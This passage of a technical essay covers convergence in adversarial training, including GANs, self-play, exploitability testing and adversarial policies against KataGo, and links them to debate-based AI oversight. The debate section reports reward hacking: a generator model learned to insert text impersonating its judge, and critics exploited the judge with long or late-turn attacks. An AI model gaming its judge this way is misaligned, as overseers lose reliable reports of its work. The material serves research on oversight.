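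Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that a GAN may have no Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose one-dimensional real data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 2, while the generator's outputs can have a standard deviation of at most 1. The best generator centres its narrower curve on the data. By the formula for D*, the best discriminator then gives an output of 0 a one-in-three chance of being real and an output of 3 a 94% chance, because the real data are more spread out. The generator can gain against that discriminator by shifting its whole curve to either side, so the pair is not an equilibrium, and the discriminator would respond to the shift.

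Their experiment with a frozen discriminator, mentioned earlier, covered three GAN designs, each trained on digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps. They then trained only the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases the images lost their quality completely even as the generator's loss fell, so the discriminators had been useful only while they kept learning.

Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the test but let the discriminator respond before each generator step, with a penalty on how far it moved. The loss changed little and the images kept their quality. They call a point that passes an exact version of this test a proximal equilibrium. As *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains, proximal equilibria range from Nash equilibria, where the discriminator can't respond, to Stackelberg equilibria, where it can respond freely. So a GAN that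 fails the Nash test may still have reached a meaningful equilibrium, but one that depends on the discriminator still being able to respond.

### BigGAN and late collapse

A training run can also reach good weights and then lose them. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, trained on ImageNet photographs. BigGAN raised the best Inception Score, which rewards images that are both recognisable and varied, from 52.5 to 166.5, but its training usually collapsed. A smaller version with a batch size of 1,024 ran for a million steps without trouble. With a batch size of 2,048 and wider networks, eight runs of the main design collapsed after about 165,000 steps on average. Brock and colleagues reported scores from checkpoints saved just before the collapse.

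Among the statistics tested as early warnings of collapse, the most informative was the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch an input. In a few of the generator's layers, this value grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Capping it stopped the growth but didn't prevent the collapse, so the growth appears to be a symptom and not the whole cause.

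The discriminator's loss fell towards zero and then jumped. Before the collapse, discriminators had memorised the training set. They classified over 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of validation images, about the same as guessing.

Brock and colleagues found that an R1 penalty of strength 10 made training stable but cut the Inception Score by 45%. At strength 1, the lowest setting that prevented sudden collapse, the penalty still cut the score by 20%. They got better results by constraining the discriminator less, letting training collapse, and keeping a checkpoint from before the collapse. Training remained stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps on a much larger dataset of 292 million images, which suggests that more data may help.

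The evaluation used a moving average of the generator's weights instead of the final weights. This is common and effective with GANs, but the regret theorems about average policies don't cover averaged weights.

### Reading the signs during training

| Sign | Possible causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Losses oscillate | The players are circling, or the gradients are noisy | Halve both learning rates and compare the size of the swings |
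| Mode collapse: the generator makes only a few kinds of output | The generator is exploiting the current discriminator, or both players are stuck | See whether the missing kinds change over time |
| The discriminator's loss is near zero | The generator is far behind, or the discriminator has memorised its data | Measure the discriminator's accuracy on unseen real data |
| Quality collapses late in training | The best weights were a point the players passed through | Keep regular checkpoints and continue past the apparent finish |
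| Losses are flat | An equilibrium, a spurious stopping point, slow drift or a small orbit | Freeze one player and train the other |

The learning-rate check follows from the Dirac-GAN. If the players are circling, halving η leaves the circle about the same size and doubles the number of steps per lap. Swings caused by noisy gradients shrink instead.

Mode collapse often begins as the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator, which is to always produce the image that the discriminator rates as most likely to be real. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator would cause this. Once the discriminator learns to reject these images, the generator may move on to another kind, as it did in the earlier experiment with 16 clusters. If the same kinds of image stay missing from the generator's output, the players may have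 stopped at a bad local equilibrium. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues hypothesise that such equilibria cause mode collapse, and observe that the discriminator often has steep gradients near some real images at them (*On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, 2017). Their proposed remedy, a gradient penalty called DRAGAN, doesn't make the Dirac-GAN converge.

A near-perfect discriminator slows the generator much more under some generator losses than others. Suppose the discriminator assigns a generated image a probability D of 0.001 of being real. The gradient of the generator's loss with respect to the discriminator's raw score then has size 0.001 if the generator minimises log(1 − D), but 0.999 if it minimises −log D. A developer who sees the discriminator's loss approach zero should therefore check which loss the generator uses before concluding that the generator has stopped learning.

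Flat losses are the most misleading sign. At the equilibrium of the 2014 game, V is −log 4, or about −1.386. But V also has this value whenever a discriminator that has learned nothing outputs one half for every image, however bad the generator is. Flat losses can also hide movement. If the players in the Dirac-GAN circle at a distance of 0.1, the generator's output swings between −0.1 and 0.1 forever, while L stays within about 0.0025 of −1.386, a change so small that ordinary sampling noise would hide it. Mescheder and colleagues say that no measure reliably detects non-convergence in high-dimensional problems, which is why they ran their main comparison on two-dimensional data.

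### Good generators without an equilibrium

GAN developers could tolerate these failures to converge because they wanted good images, and an equilibrium was only a means to that end. BigGAN set a new standard for image quality with weights saved before training collapsed. Berard and colleagues question whether a good generator requires a Nash equilibrium, and even whether a Nash equilibrium with good performance exists.

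Stability has also improved. In January 2025, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* introduced R3GAN, a design that drops many of the tricks earlier GANs needed. Its relativistic loss depends only on the difference between the scores of a generated image and a real one, and is combined with the R1 and R2 penalties. The paper proves local convergence and reports results competitive with the best models of similar size.

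In the Dirac-GAN, the real data point always scores zero, so the relativistic loss leaves the game unchanged and the players still circle. Only the penalties make them converge. R3GAN's stability in this test case therefore comes from a technique from 2018, though the relativistic loss may have other benefits with more varied data.

*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos and credits R3GAN's loss function with preventing mode collapse. That claim goes further than the convergence proof, which covers only players that start near an equilibrium and so guarantees nothing for a network with random initial weights.

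### Why an oversight argument needs more than good samples

GAN developers choose their checkpoints with a measure from outside the game. Heusel and colleagues ended training when the FID of their best models no longer improved, and Brock and colleagues went back to the weights from before the collapse. This works because there are real images to compare with, and because anyone can look at the results. A debate about a question beyond the judge's ability has no comparable set of answers already known to be honest. The judge's verdicts can't replace one, because the debaters train to win them. A rising win rate is therefore a measure from inside the game, more like a falling generator loss than an improving FID.

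Developers should still test debaters on questions with known answers. But people need debate least for those questions, and a model could be honest on them while exploiting the judge's weaknesses on others. With images, by contrast, the outside measure applies to the same outputs that people will use.

Training GANs is also easier because developers usually discard the discriminator afterwards. Brock and colleagues considered it acceptable that their discriminator had memorised the training images, because its role was to provide a learning signal for the generator, not to generalise. In a prover-verifier game, however, the verifier is often the model developers intend to use, and in doubly-efficient debate the second model must keep finding errors in new answers. A verifier that was right on 98% of its training proofs but no better than chance on new ones would be useless.

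The frozen-discriminator experiment is similar to the check on a frozen verifier that Anil and colleagues recommend. In all six of Farnia and Ozdaglar's cases, the generator scored better against the frozen discriminator while producing much worse images. The researchers could tell because the damage was visible. If a prover's answers got worse in the same way and nobody could check them, its developers would see only that it was becoming more convincing.

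## Choose opponents and test for exploitability: the record of multi-agent reinforcement learning

Unlike GANs, board and card games have rules that decide who has won, and in a small enough game a computer can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would gain against a trained player. Reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to wins more likely, has produced players stronger than any human at several of these games. In Go, researchers then trained opponents that beat one of these superhuman players in nearly every game.

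### Three checkpoints in a circle

In the simplest form of self-play, a model trains only against its latest version. Suppose a run saves checkpoints A, B and C, in that order, and the developer later plays them against one another. Each entry is the probability that the row player wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 50% |

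Training against only the latest opponent can cycle through the same policies even though each new checkpoint beats the one before it. For example, if B beats A in 70% of games, C beats B in 70%, and A beats C in 60%, a model that trains only against C is rewarded for playing like A again, and the cycle repeats. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, those three win rates add up to an apparent gain of about 365 points per cycle, although each cycle ends with the policy it started from.

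Within this table, the solution is to play A in 40% of games, B in 20% and C in 40%. This mixture wins exactly half its games against each of the three.

This is the same cycling as in matching pennies, but with whole policies instead of probabilities. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that hidden information and simultaneous moves cause such cycles of best responses. Self-play can then end with maximally exploitable policies.

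### Pools, populations and leagues

The simplest remedy is to draw opponents from a pool of saved checkpoints. A wins only 47% of its games against an equal mix of A, B and C, so the model no longer gains by going back to A. However, this leaves fewer games against the current opponent. The pool is also limited to checkpoints the run has already produced, so playing against all of them won't reveal a weakness that none of them exploits.

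Playing exact best responses to an equally weighted pool of past policies is fictitious play, whose average policy converges in two-player zero-sum games. Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (NFSP, 2016) adapts it by having each player train two neural networks. The first uses reinforcement learning to find a best response to the opponents' current play. The second learns to imitate the player's past best responses from a stored random sample of those actions. The player acts using the first network with a small probability (0.1 is a common default) and the second otherwise. The second network approximates the average policy, so the developer can deploy it without storing hundreds of checkpoints.

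Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture more carefully:

1. Play every pair of policies in the population and record the results in a payoff table.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of that table.
3. Train a new policy to beat the equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and repeat.

With the table above, step 2 gives the 40:20:40 mixture. If a new policy D beats this mixture in 65% of games, the mixture is not an equilibrium of the full game, and D joins the population. The mixture can't be exploited if even the best possible D wins only half its games. This procedure builds on double oracle, which is guaranteed to reach that point when each best response is exact. But Rudolph and colleagues point out that both methods can need many iterations, each of which requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem.

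DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, in a league with three kinds of player. Main agents trained against themselves and against saved copies of all the league's players, and more often played the opponents they found hardest to beat. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. DeepMind saved copies of all three kinds as future opponents, and occasionally reset the exploiters to weights learned from human games so that they would start a new search for weaknesses. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. This ranking measures its strength against people, but not how well a new exploiter would have done against the final agents.

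### Policy gradients against the specialised methods

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had turned to these methods too quickly, and that ordinary policy gradients would do as well if properly tuned. They compared seven algorithms on five two-player zero-sum games with hidden information: a version of Liar's Dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on small boards where players can't see each other's moves. Three were policy-gradient methods: PPO (the most widely used), PPG and magnetic mirror descent. The others were NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER (based on regret minimisation) and R-NaD (a regularised method designed for games).

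For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs of 10 million steps each. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, another 1,750 runs, so that lucky seeds would not decide the comparison. They measured every policy's exploitability exactly.

The three policy-gradient methods did best and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did poorly in most games. On the four board games, its median setting had an exploitability between 0.99 and 1, where 1 is the maximum, and even its tenth-percentile setting, counting from the best, was between 0.72 and 0.80. Training each best response for longer increased exploitability, presumably because it left time to add fewer policies to the population.

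Fictitious play is slow even when the best responses are exact. After 512 iterations, its exploitability was still 0.10, 0.19 and 0.29 on three of the board games. A form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which tracks regret separately for each situation a player can recognise, reached about 0.001 or less on all three. But that method works on a full table of the game, so it is hard to apply to larger games.

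The "ordinary" policy gradients did best with an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, of between 0.05 and 0.2, which is higher than the defaults of 0 to 0.01 in seven popular software libraries. This bonus acts much like the penalty for leaving a reference policy that made players settle in the earlier examples, so the experiment supports regularised self-play more than naive self-play. The low defaults may also explain why earlier comparisons found policy gradients so weak.

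Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the games resemble one another, that they tested only one version of each rival approach, and that all the methods were probably still improving at 10 million steps. Doing better than the rivals also doesn't show that a method has reached equilibrium. In a check of their code, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of 0.14 on one hidden tic-tac-toe game and 0.20 on one hidden Hex game, both played on boards with only nine cells. In a game without draws, 0.20 means that the opponent found for the test wins 60% of games.

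There is also some theoretical support. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) prove in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that one policy-gradient method converges to a regularised equilibrium in its best iterate, which need not be the last. None of this extends to general-sum games such as the linear-quadratic ones in which Mazumdar and colleagues observed policy gradient moving away from the equilibrium.

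### Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent can't see, which allows more than 10³³ arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned the game by self-play with R-NaD, a form of the moving-reference method described earlier. The paper claims that DeepNash's training converged empirically to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

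The evidence for that claim is weaker than it sounds. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in a game this large, and Rudolph and colleagues list the DeepNash paper among those that report no exact figure. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues object in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had left the site by then. Those who remained didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. In a symmetric game, an equilibrium player loses at most half its games on average, so the losses to these top players are weak evidence, from very few games, that DeepNash was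 some way from equilibrium.

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, and gave it a harder test. To damp the cycles that hidden information causes, its self-play starts with strong regularisation and large updates and reduces both together as training proceeds. When they weakened the regularisation too quickly, the policy improved fast at first, then lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

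Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and earned $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues put DeepNash's cost at $3 million to $4.5 million.

This is much better evidence than a ladder ranking, because the opponent was looking for weaknesses in a player whose strategy was fixed. But one person can try only a handful of ideas in 20 games, whereas a trained opponent can play millions.

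One experiment with Ataraxos shows how training against itself can mislead a program. Before each move, Ataraxos simulates games between copies of its own network and adjusts its policy towards the moves that did well. A penalty keeps the adjusted policy near the original. With the penalty, this search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 without search to 2,218. Search without the penalty lowered the rating to 1,733, because the chosen moves exploited quirks of the network that other opponents didn't share.

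Results from Ataraxos and a program for the strategy game Generals.io favor deploying a moving average of the weights over the latest weights. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained with plain policy gradients and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The moving average consistently played better than the latest weights. For Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues found the average as good or better, with less variation between runs. As with BigGAN's averaged weights, this is a practical finding that each developer should check on their own system.

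### Measuring exploitability exactly and approximately

To measure exploitability exactly, a computer fixes one player's policy and finds the best response by working backwards from the end of the game. In each situation the responder can recognise, it weighs the possible hidden states by how likely the fixed policy makes them and picks the action with the highest average payoff. Rudolph and colleagues do this in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for games with up to 27 million such situations. They halve the sum of the two best-response payoffs, so their figures are half those given by the definition in the first section.

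This becomes infeasible in larger games. Two-player limit poker, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, is barely feasible, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible states. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore train an opponent instead. If one player's policy is frozen, the other player faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, so reinforcement learning can look for a best response. Their version also lets the opponent use the frozen policy while searching for moves.

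As with the frozen-debater check in the safety case sketch, the result is only a lower bound on the frozen policy's exploitability. If the new opponent gains little, the frozen policy may be strong or the opponent's training may have gone badly, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

Timbers and colleagues measured how much exploitability the method misses. In two small games, a neural-network opponent found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. In a large poker game, it found 99% of what an opponent could win from a player who acts at random, but only 69% against a player who uses the very simple strategy of always calling. An older poker-specific method found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who always calls. Testing with two different methods is therefore more useful than running the same method twice.

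Their chess experiment is a clearer warning that a trained opponent can miss a program's weaknesses. The opponent learned to beat an early checkpoint of a chess program but failed against every checkpoint from twice as much training onward. Even the full program was too weak to beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so it surely had weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won a game against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from.

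Matches against a near-equilibrium player can't replace an exploitability test either. Timbers and colleagues trained a poker player with a standard policy-gradient method and found that it was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. A near-equilibrium opponent still won only 30% of what it could have won against this player. An equilibrium policy guards against losses but isn't optimized to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

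A cross-play table, like the one for A, B and C, records the results of matches between saved players. It makes cycles easy to spot because it shows when an older checkpoint beats a newer one. But it can't show a weakness that no player in the table exploits. If C beat both A and B, the table would have no cycle and C would seem to need no more training, yet a fourth policy that nobody had trained might beat C every time.

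### Superhuman Go programs and the opponents that beat them

That is roughly what happened with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a V100 graphics processor. It combines a neural network with a search, whose strength is set by the number of positions it examines before each move, measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

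In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the finished program, so training began against early KataGo checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

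Training the first adversary took 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. A ban on early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary exposed a much deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 96% of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. At ten million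 visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 36 of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a circle like that of A, B and C. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such circles become rarer in real games as skill increases, but this one includes KataGo, a superhuman player.

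Other Go programs shared the flaw, and a human could exploit it too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer assistance.

KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it to study, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had previously exploited its tendency to misjudge rings. Self-play removes the mistakes that a copy of the player can exploit, but a copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same way. Neither side therefore has a reason to build or attack one, and KataGo loses no training games because of them. Strong opponents trying to play well seldom test this weakness either, and every match result that made KataGo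 look unbeatable came from such opponents.

KataGo was far from a global equilibrium, even though more self-play kept making it stronger. Go has no hidden information, so an unbeatable player would not need to randomise.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the new networks, the adversary used a variant of the same attack to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

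In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later networks and tried two more. The first was nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was causing the weakness. They then trained adversaries against each repaired program.

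| Repair | Adversary trained afterwards | Its win rate | Visits used by the Go program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 network | New attack without a ring | 91% | 512 |
| Same repair, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same repair, May 2024 network | Retrained ring attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
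| Same repair | Separate adversary that never met the earlier rounds | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The attack without a ring took 6% of the compute used to train its target. The ninth adversary took 26%, and the separate one less than 5%. The repairs helped somewhat: the separate adversary's win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits, and attacks on repaired programs generally needed more compute for each percentage point gained. But every repair worked best against attacks the program had already encountered.

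The nine rounds also produced a cross-play table. Given at least a little search, each version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and most adversaries beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Within the table, both sides improved steadily without cycling. But the final KataGo, at 512 visits, still lost most of its games to an opponent from outside the table.

Three of the adversaries, from rounds five, six and eight, did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all of those versions, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck. Someone who had seen only the three earlier results might have wrongly concluded that KataGo was now robust.

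Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause. An opponent with identical habits gives a player little reason to explore. The argument is plausible but incomplete. KataGo kept failing even after training on many games with rings, and each small change in the ring's shape fooled it again, although human players handle all the variants easily. This suggests that the networks generalise badly from their training examples, which better opponents alone may not fix. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more broadly. Both Go papers suggest that PSRO or the method behind DeepNash might do better, but neither paper tested them on Go.

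### A procedure for testing a trained player

The following steps suit any two-player zero-sum training run in which computing exploitability exactly is impractical. If the game is small enough, the exact calculation is the better choice. In one small poker game, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train an opponent, while the exact calculation took 30 microseconds.

1. **Log more than the current win rate.** Save checkpoints at regular intervals. Record each new checkpoint's results against a fixed set of old ones, the randomness of its policy, and complete games, so that someone can see how it loses. A sudden fall in randomness is a reason to test early.

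2. **Fill in a cross-play table as checkpoints accumulate.** If an old checkpoint beats a new one, the run may be cycling, and a larger pool or stronger regularisation is the first thing to try. A table without cycles is no reason to skip the next step.

3. **Run frozen-opponent tests during training and before deployment.** A short test makes sense whenever progress flattens and after every repair. The long test belongs at the end, on exactly the policy that will be deployed, with the same search, sampling and weight averaging. Freeze each role in turn.

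4. **Check that the tester works.** Run it first on an early checkpoint that is known to be weak. Then start several testers from different places, such as random weights, an early checkpoint and a previous successful attacker, and let them face easier versions of the target first. A tester that has never won a game has told you almost nothing.

5. **Set the compute budget from past attacks.** A budget of 1% of training compute would have found KataGo's passing trick and missed the rings. The later attacks with published shares took between just under 5% and 26%, so about a quarter of the player's training compute is a sensible budget for the final test. This comes from one game and one family of programs, and other games may need more.

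6. **After a successful attack, repair the player and train new attackers.** The passing trick was easier to find than the ring attack, and the second came to light only after Wang and colleagues had blocked the first. Results from attackers that trained before the repair don't count as evidence that it worked.

7. **Report a lower bound along with the effort behind it.** Give the attackers' starting points, their access to the frozen player, their compute as a share of the player's, the number of games and whether the win rate was still rising. Timbers and colleagues note that the training an attacker needs is informative in itself. A chess player with one obscure losing line and a player who always resigns can be equally exploitable, but the first is much harder to beat.

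Suppose two debaters each win half their debates against each other. With the debaters frozen, one new opponent wins 62% of its debates against the first, and another wins 58% against the second. The gains are 0.12 and 0.08, so the report should give exploitability as at least their sum, 0.20, before accounting for sampling error. If an attacker wins none of 50 games, its true win rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a stronger attacker could win more often.

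## Train debaters and other opposed language models: what has been observed

A judge decides who wins a debate, and unlike the rules of Go, the judge can be wrong. Most researchers who train debaters therefore use mathematics or coding problems, where they can check afterwards whether the winning answer was correct.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Google DeepMind ran the most detailed experiment so far. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model acts as the judge and its verdicts are the reward. Reward hacking means raising that reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

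The trained model plays both sides, writing a solution as the generator and arguing against it as the critic. It reasons privately before writing in each role. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training, then judges whether the generator's final answer is correct. It gives eight independent verdicts, and if six of them favour the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Overlong critiques and bad formatting incur additional penalties, so the game is constant-sum only when neither player is penalised.

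On its own, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, much as a new model might surpass the older one that supervises it. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. The first used the same judge but no critic. The second set rewards by checking answers against the true ones, which neither debate nor the first method did.

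| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with true answers. The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four debate runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the peak without a critic, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

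The difference after the peak matters more than the two points. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for the many remaining steps. A developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train past that point.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with debate than without a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient held steady for most of training under debate, but declined throughout without a critic. Plain accuracy would be misleading because it can be high even when the judge ignores what the solutions contain. If the generator is right 75% of the time and the judge accepts 99% of solutions regardless of their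 content, about 75% of its verdicts are right, but the coefficient is 0.

The transcripts show how the judge failed in the runs without a critic. The generator learned to add text that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. During these runs, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The debate runs showed no such impersonation late in training, although the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

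### What these runs show about convergence

Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate to keep the two-player training stable. They don't describe what went wrong at the higher rate. Rotation between the players, which lowers the largest usable step size, would explain the instability, but so would noisier rewards. The lower rate also makes a cycle harder to see, because each cycle takes about four times as many steps and the run may end before completing one.

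They also had to limit the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict them in some such way.

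A critic can win every time even when training has converged. Suppose some long critique makes the judge reject any solution, right or wrong. A critic that always uses it can't do better, and the generator loses whatever it writes, so neither gains by changing alone. The pair is a Nash equilibrium with an exploitability of zero, even if the generator answers at random. The run would pass even a perfect exploitability test. The argument for honesty would still fail, because it also depends on the claim that the game's equilibria are honest, which is false here.

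Kenton and colleagues tested whether the players were still learning by pairing generator checkpoints with critics from 5% earlier and 5% later in training. Later generators did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given generator until about 25%. Neither pattern was consistent after those points. Accuracy on unseen problems also levelled off at about the 40% mark of training. The researchers saw no clear cycling.

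This is useful evidence that recent changes to each player's policy had stopped helping that player. It doesn't put an upper bound on exploitability, because checkpoints a few updates apart are likely to share their weaknesses, as KataGo's did. If the generator wins 60% of debates against every neighbouring critic, but a differently trained critic could reduce its win rate to 30%, exploitability is at least 0.30.

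Comparing neighbouring checkpoints is also a poor way to find a cycle. Suppose two players circle the equilibrium of matching pennies once over a whole run, with their chances of showing heads swinging between 25% and 75%. Against the current matcher, a mismatcher from 5% of the run later wins about 2 percentage points more often on average, and one from 5% earlier wins about 2 points less often. Each player appears to improve steadily, although both finish where they began. Throughout the lap, the players' possible gains from best responding to each other's current strategy total between 25 and 35 points. The older of two checkpoints does better on average only when they are more than half a lap apart. The flat results after the first 40% of DeepMind's run are evidence against such a cycle, unless it was too small or too slow to detect above the noise.

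Training a critic against a frozen generator would be a stronger test. Kenton and colleagues trained critics against frozen solutions, but for another purpose and with rewards based on true labels. One critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well. Another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, improved only slowly. These results don't measure exploitability, but the first suggests that the critic in the main runs plateaued before reaching the limit of what the model could recognise.

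Runs with similar accuracy may also differ in how the players behave. In one test with a weakened judge, prompts told the generator to answer wrongly and the critic to mislead the judge. Training soon overrode the generator's prompt, and peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts. But the critic kept inventing errors until training ended, and the judge did worse.

### One network in both roles

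Most of the theory in earlier sections concerns players with separate weights. In the DeepMind runs, one network played both roles and each training batch contained examples of both, which changes what it means for training to stop.

Write ℓ(a, c) for the generator's loss when the generator has weights a and the critic has weights c, and −ℓ for the critic's loss. Two separate networks are at a resting point only if ∂ℓ/∂a and ∂ℓ/∂c are both zero. A single network has a = c = w, and apart from a constant factor it follows the sum of the two roles' gradients,

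∂ℓ/∂a − ∂ℓ/∂c,  with both evaluated at a = c = w.

It stops when this sum is zero, which can happen because each role wants to move and the two gradients cancel. Take

ℓ(a, c) = ½(a − 1)² − ½(c + 1)².

Players with separate weights a and c converge to the equilibrium, a = 1 and c = −1. If both roles share one weight w, their gradients sum to (w − 1) + (w + 1) = 2w, so gradient descent converges to w = 0. At that point, each role could still lower its loss by ½ if it had its own weight.

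Sharing weights can also hide rotation. In the game xy, the two players' gradients are y and −x. If both players share one weight w, the gradients add up to w − w = 0, so the network stays where it starts. The lack of cycling in a shared network is therefore only weak evidence that two separate networks wouldn't cycle. Sharing doesn't rule out cycles either, since the checkpoints A, B and C in the previous section could all come from one network that trained against its own latest version.

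A large network responds to the prompt that assigns its role, so it can behave much more like two players than these one-weight examples do. Kenton and colleagues still list interference between the roles among the drawbacks of their design. Separate networks would avoid this interference but double the memory needed for the weights.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a concurrent experiment on a very similar game, in which accuracy also rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge. In that experiment, the debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the weaker of two judges was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The critic began attacking nearly every solution harshly. When it had two turns, it learned to agree in the first and attack in the second, after the generator's last chance to reply. The judge rejected more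 and more correct solutions.

The generator was able to keep improving under such a judge because the training method compares several solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, the correct ones still earn more than the average and become more likely. The signal disappears when the judge accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often, for instance because the critic wins every time.

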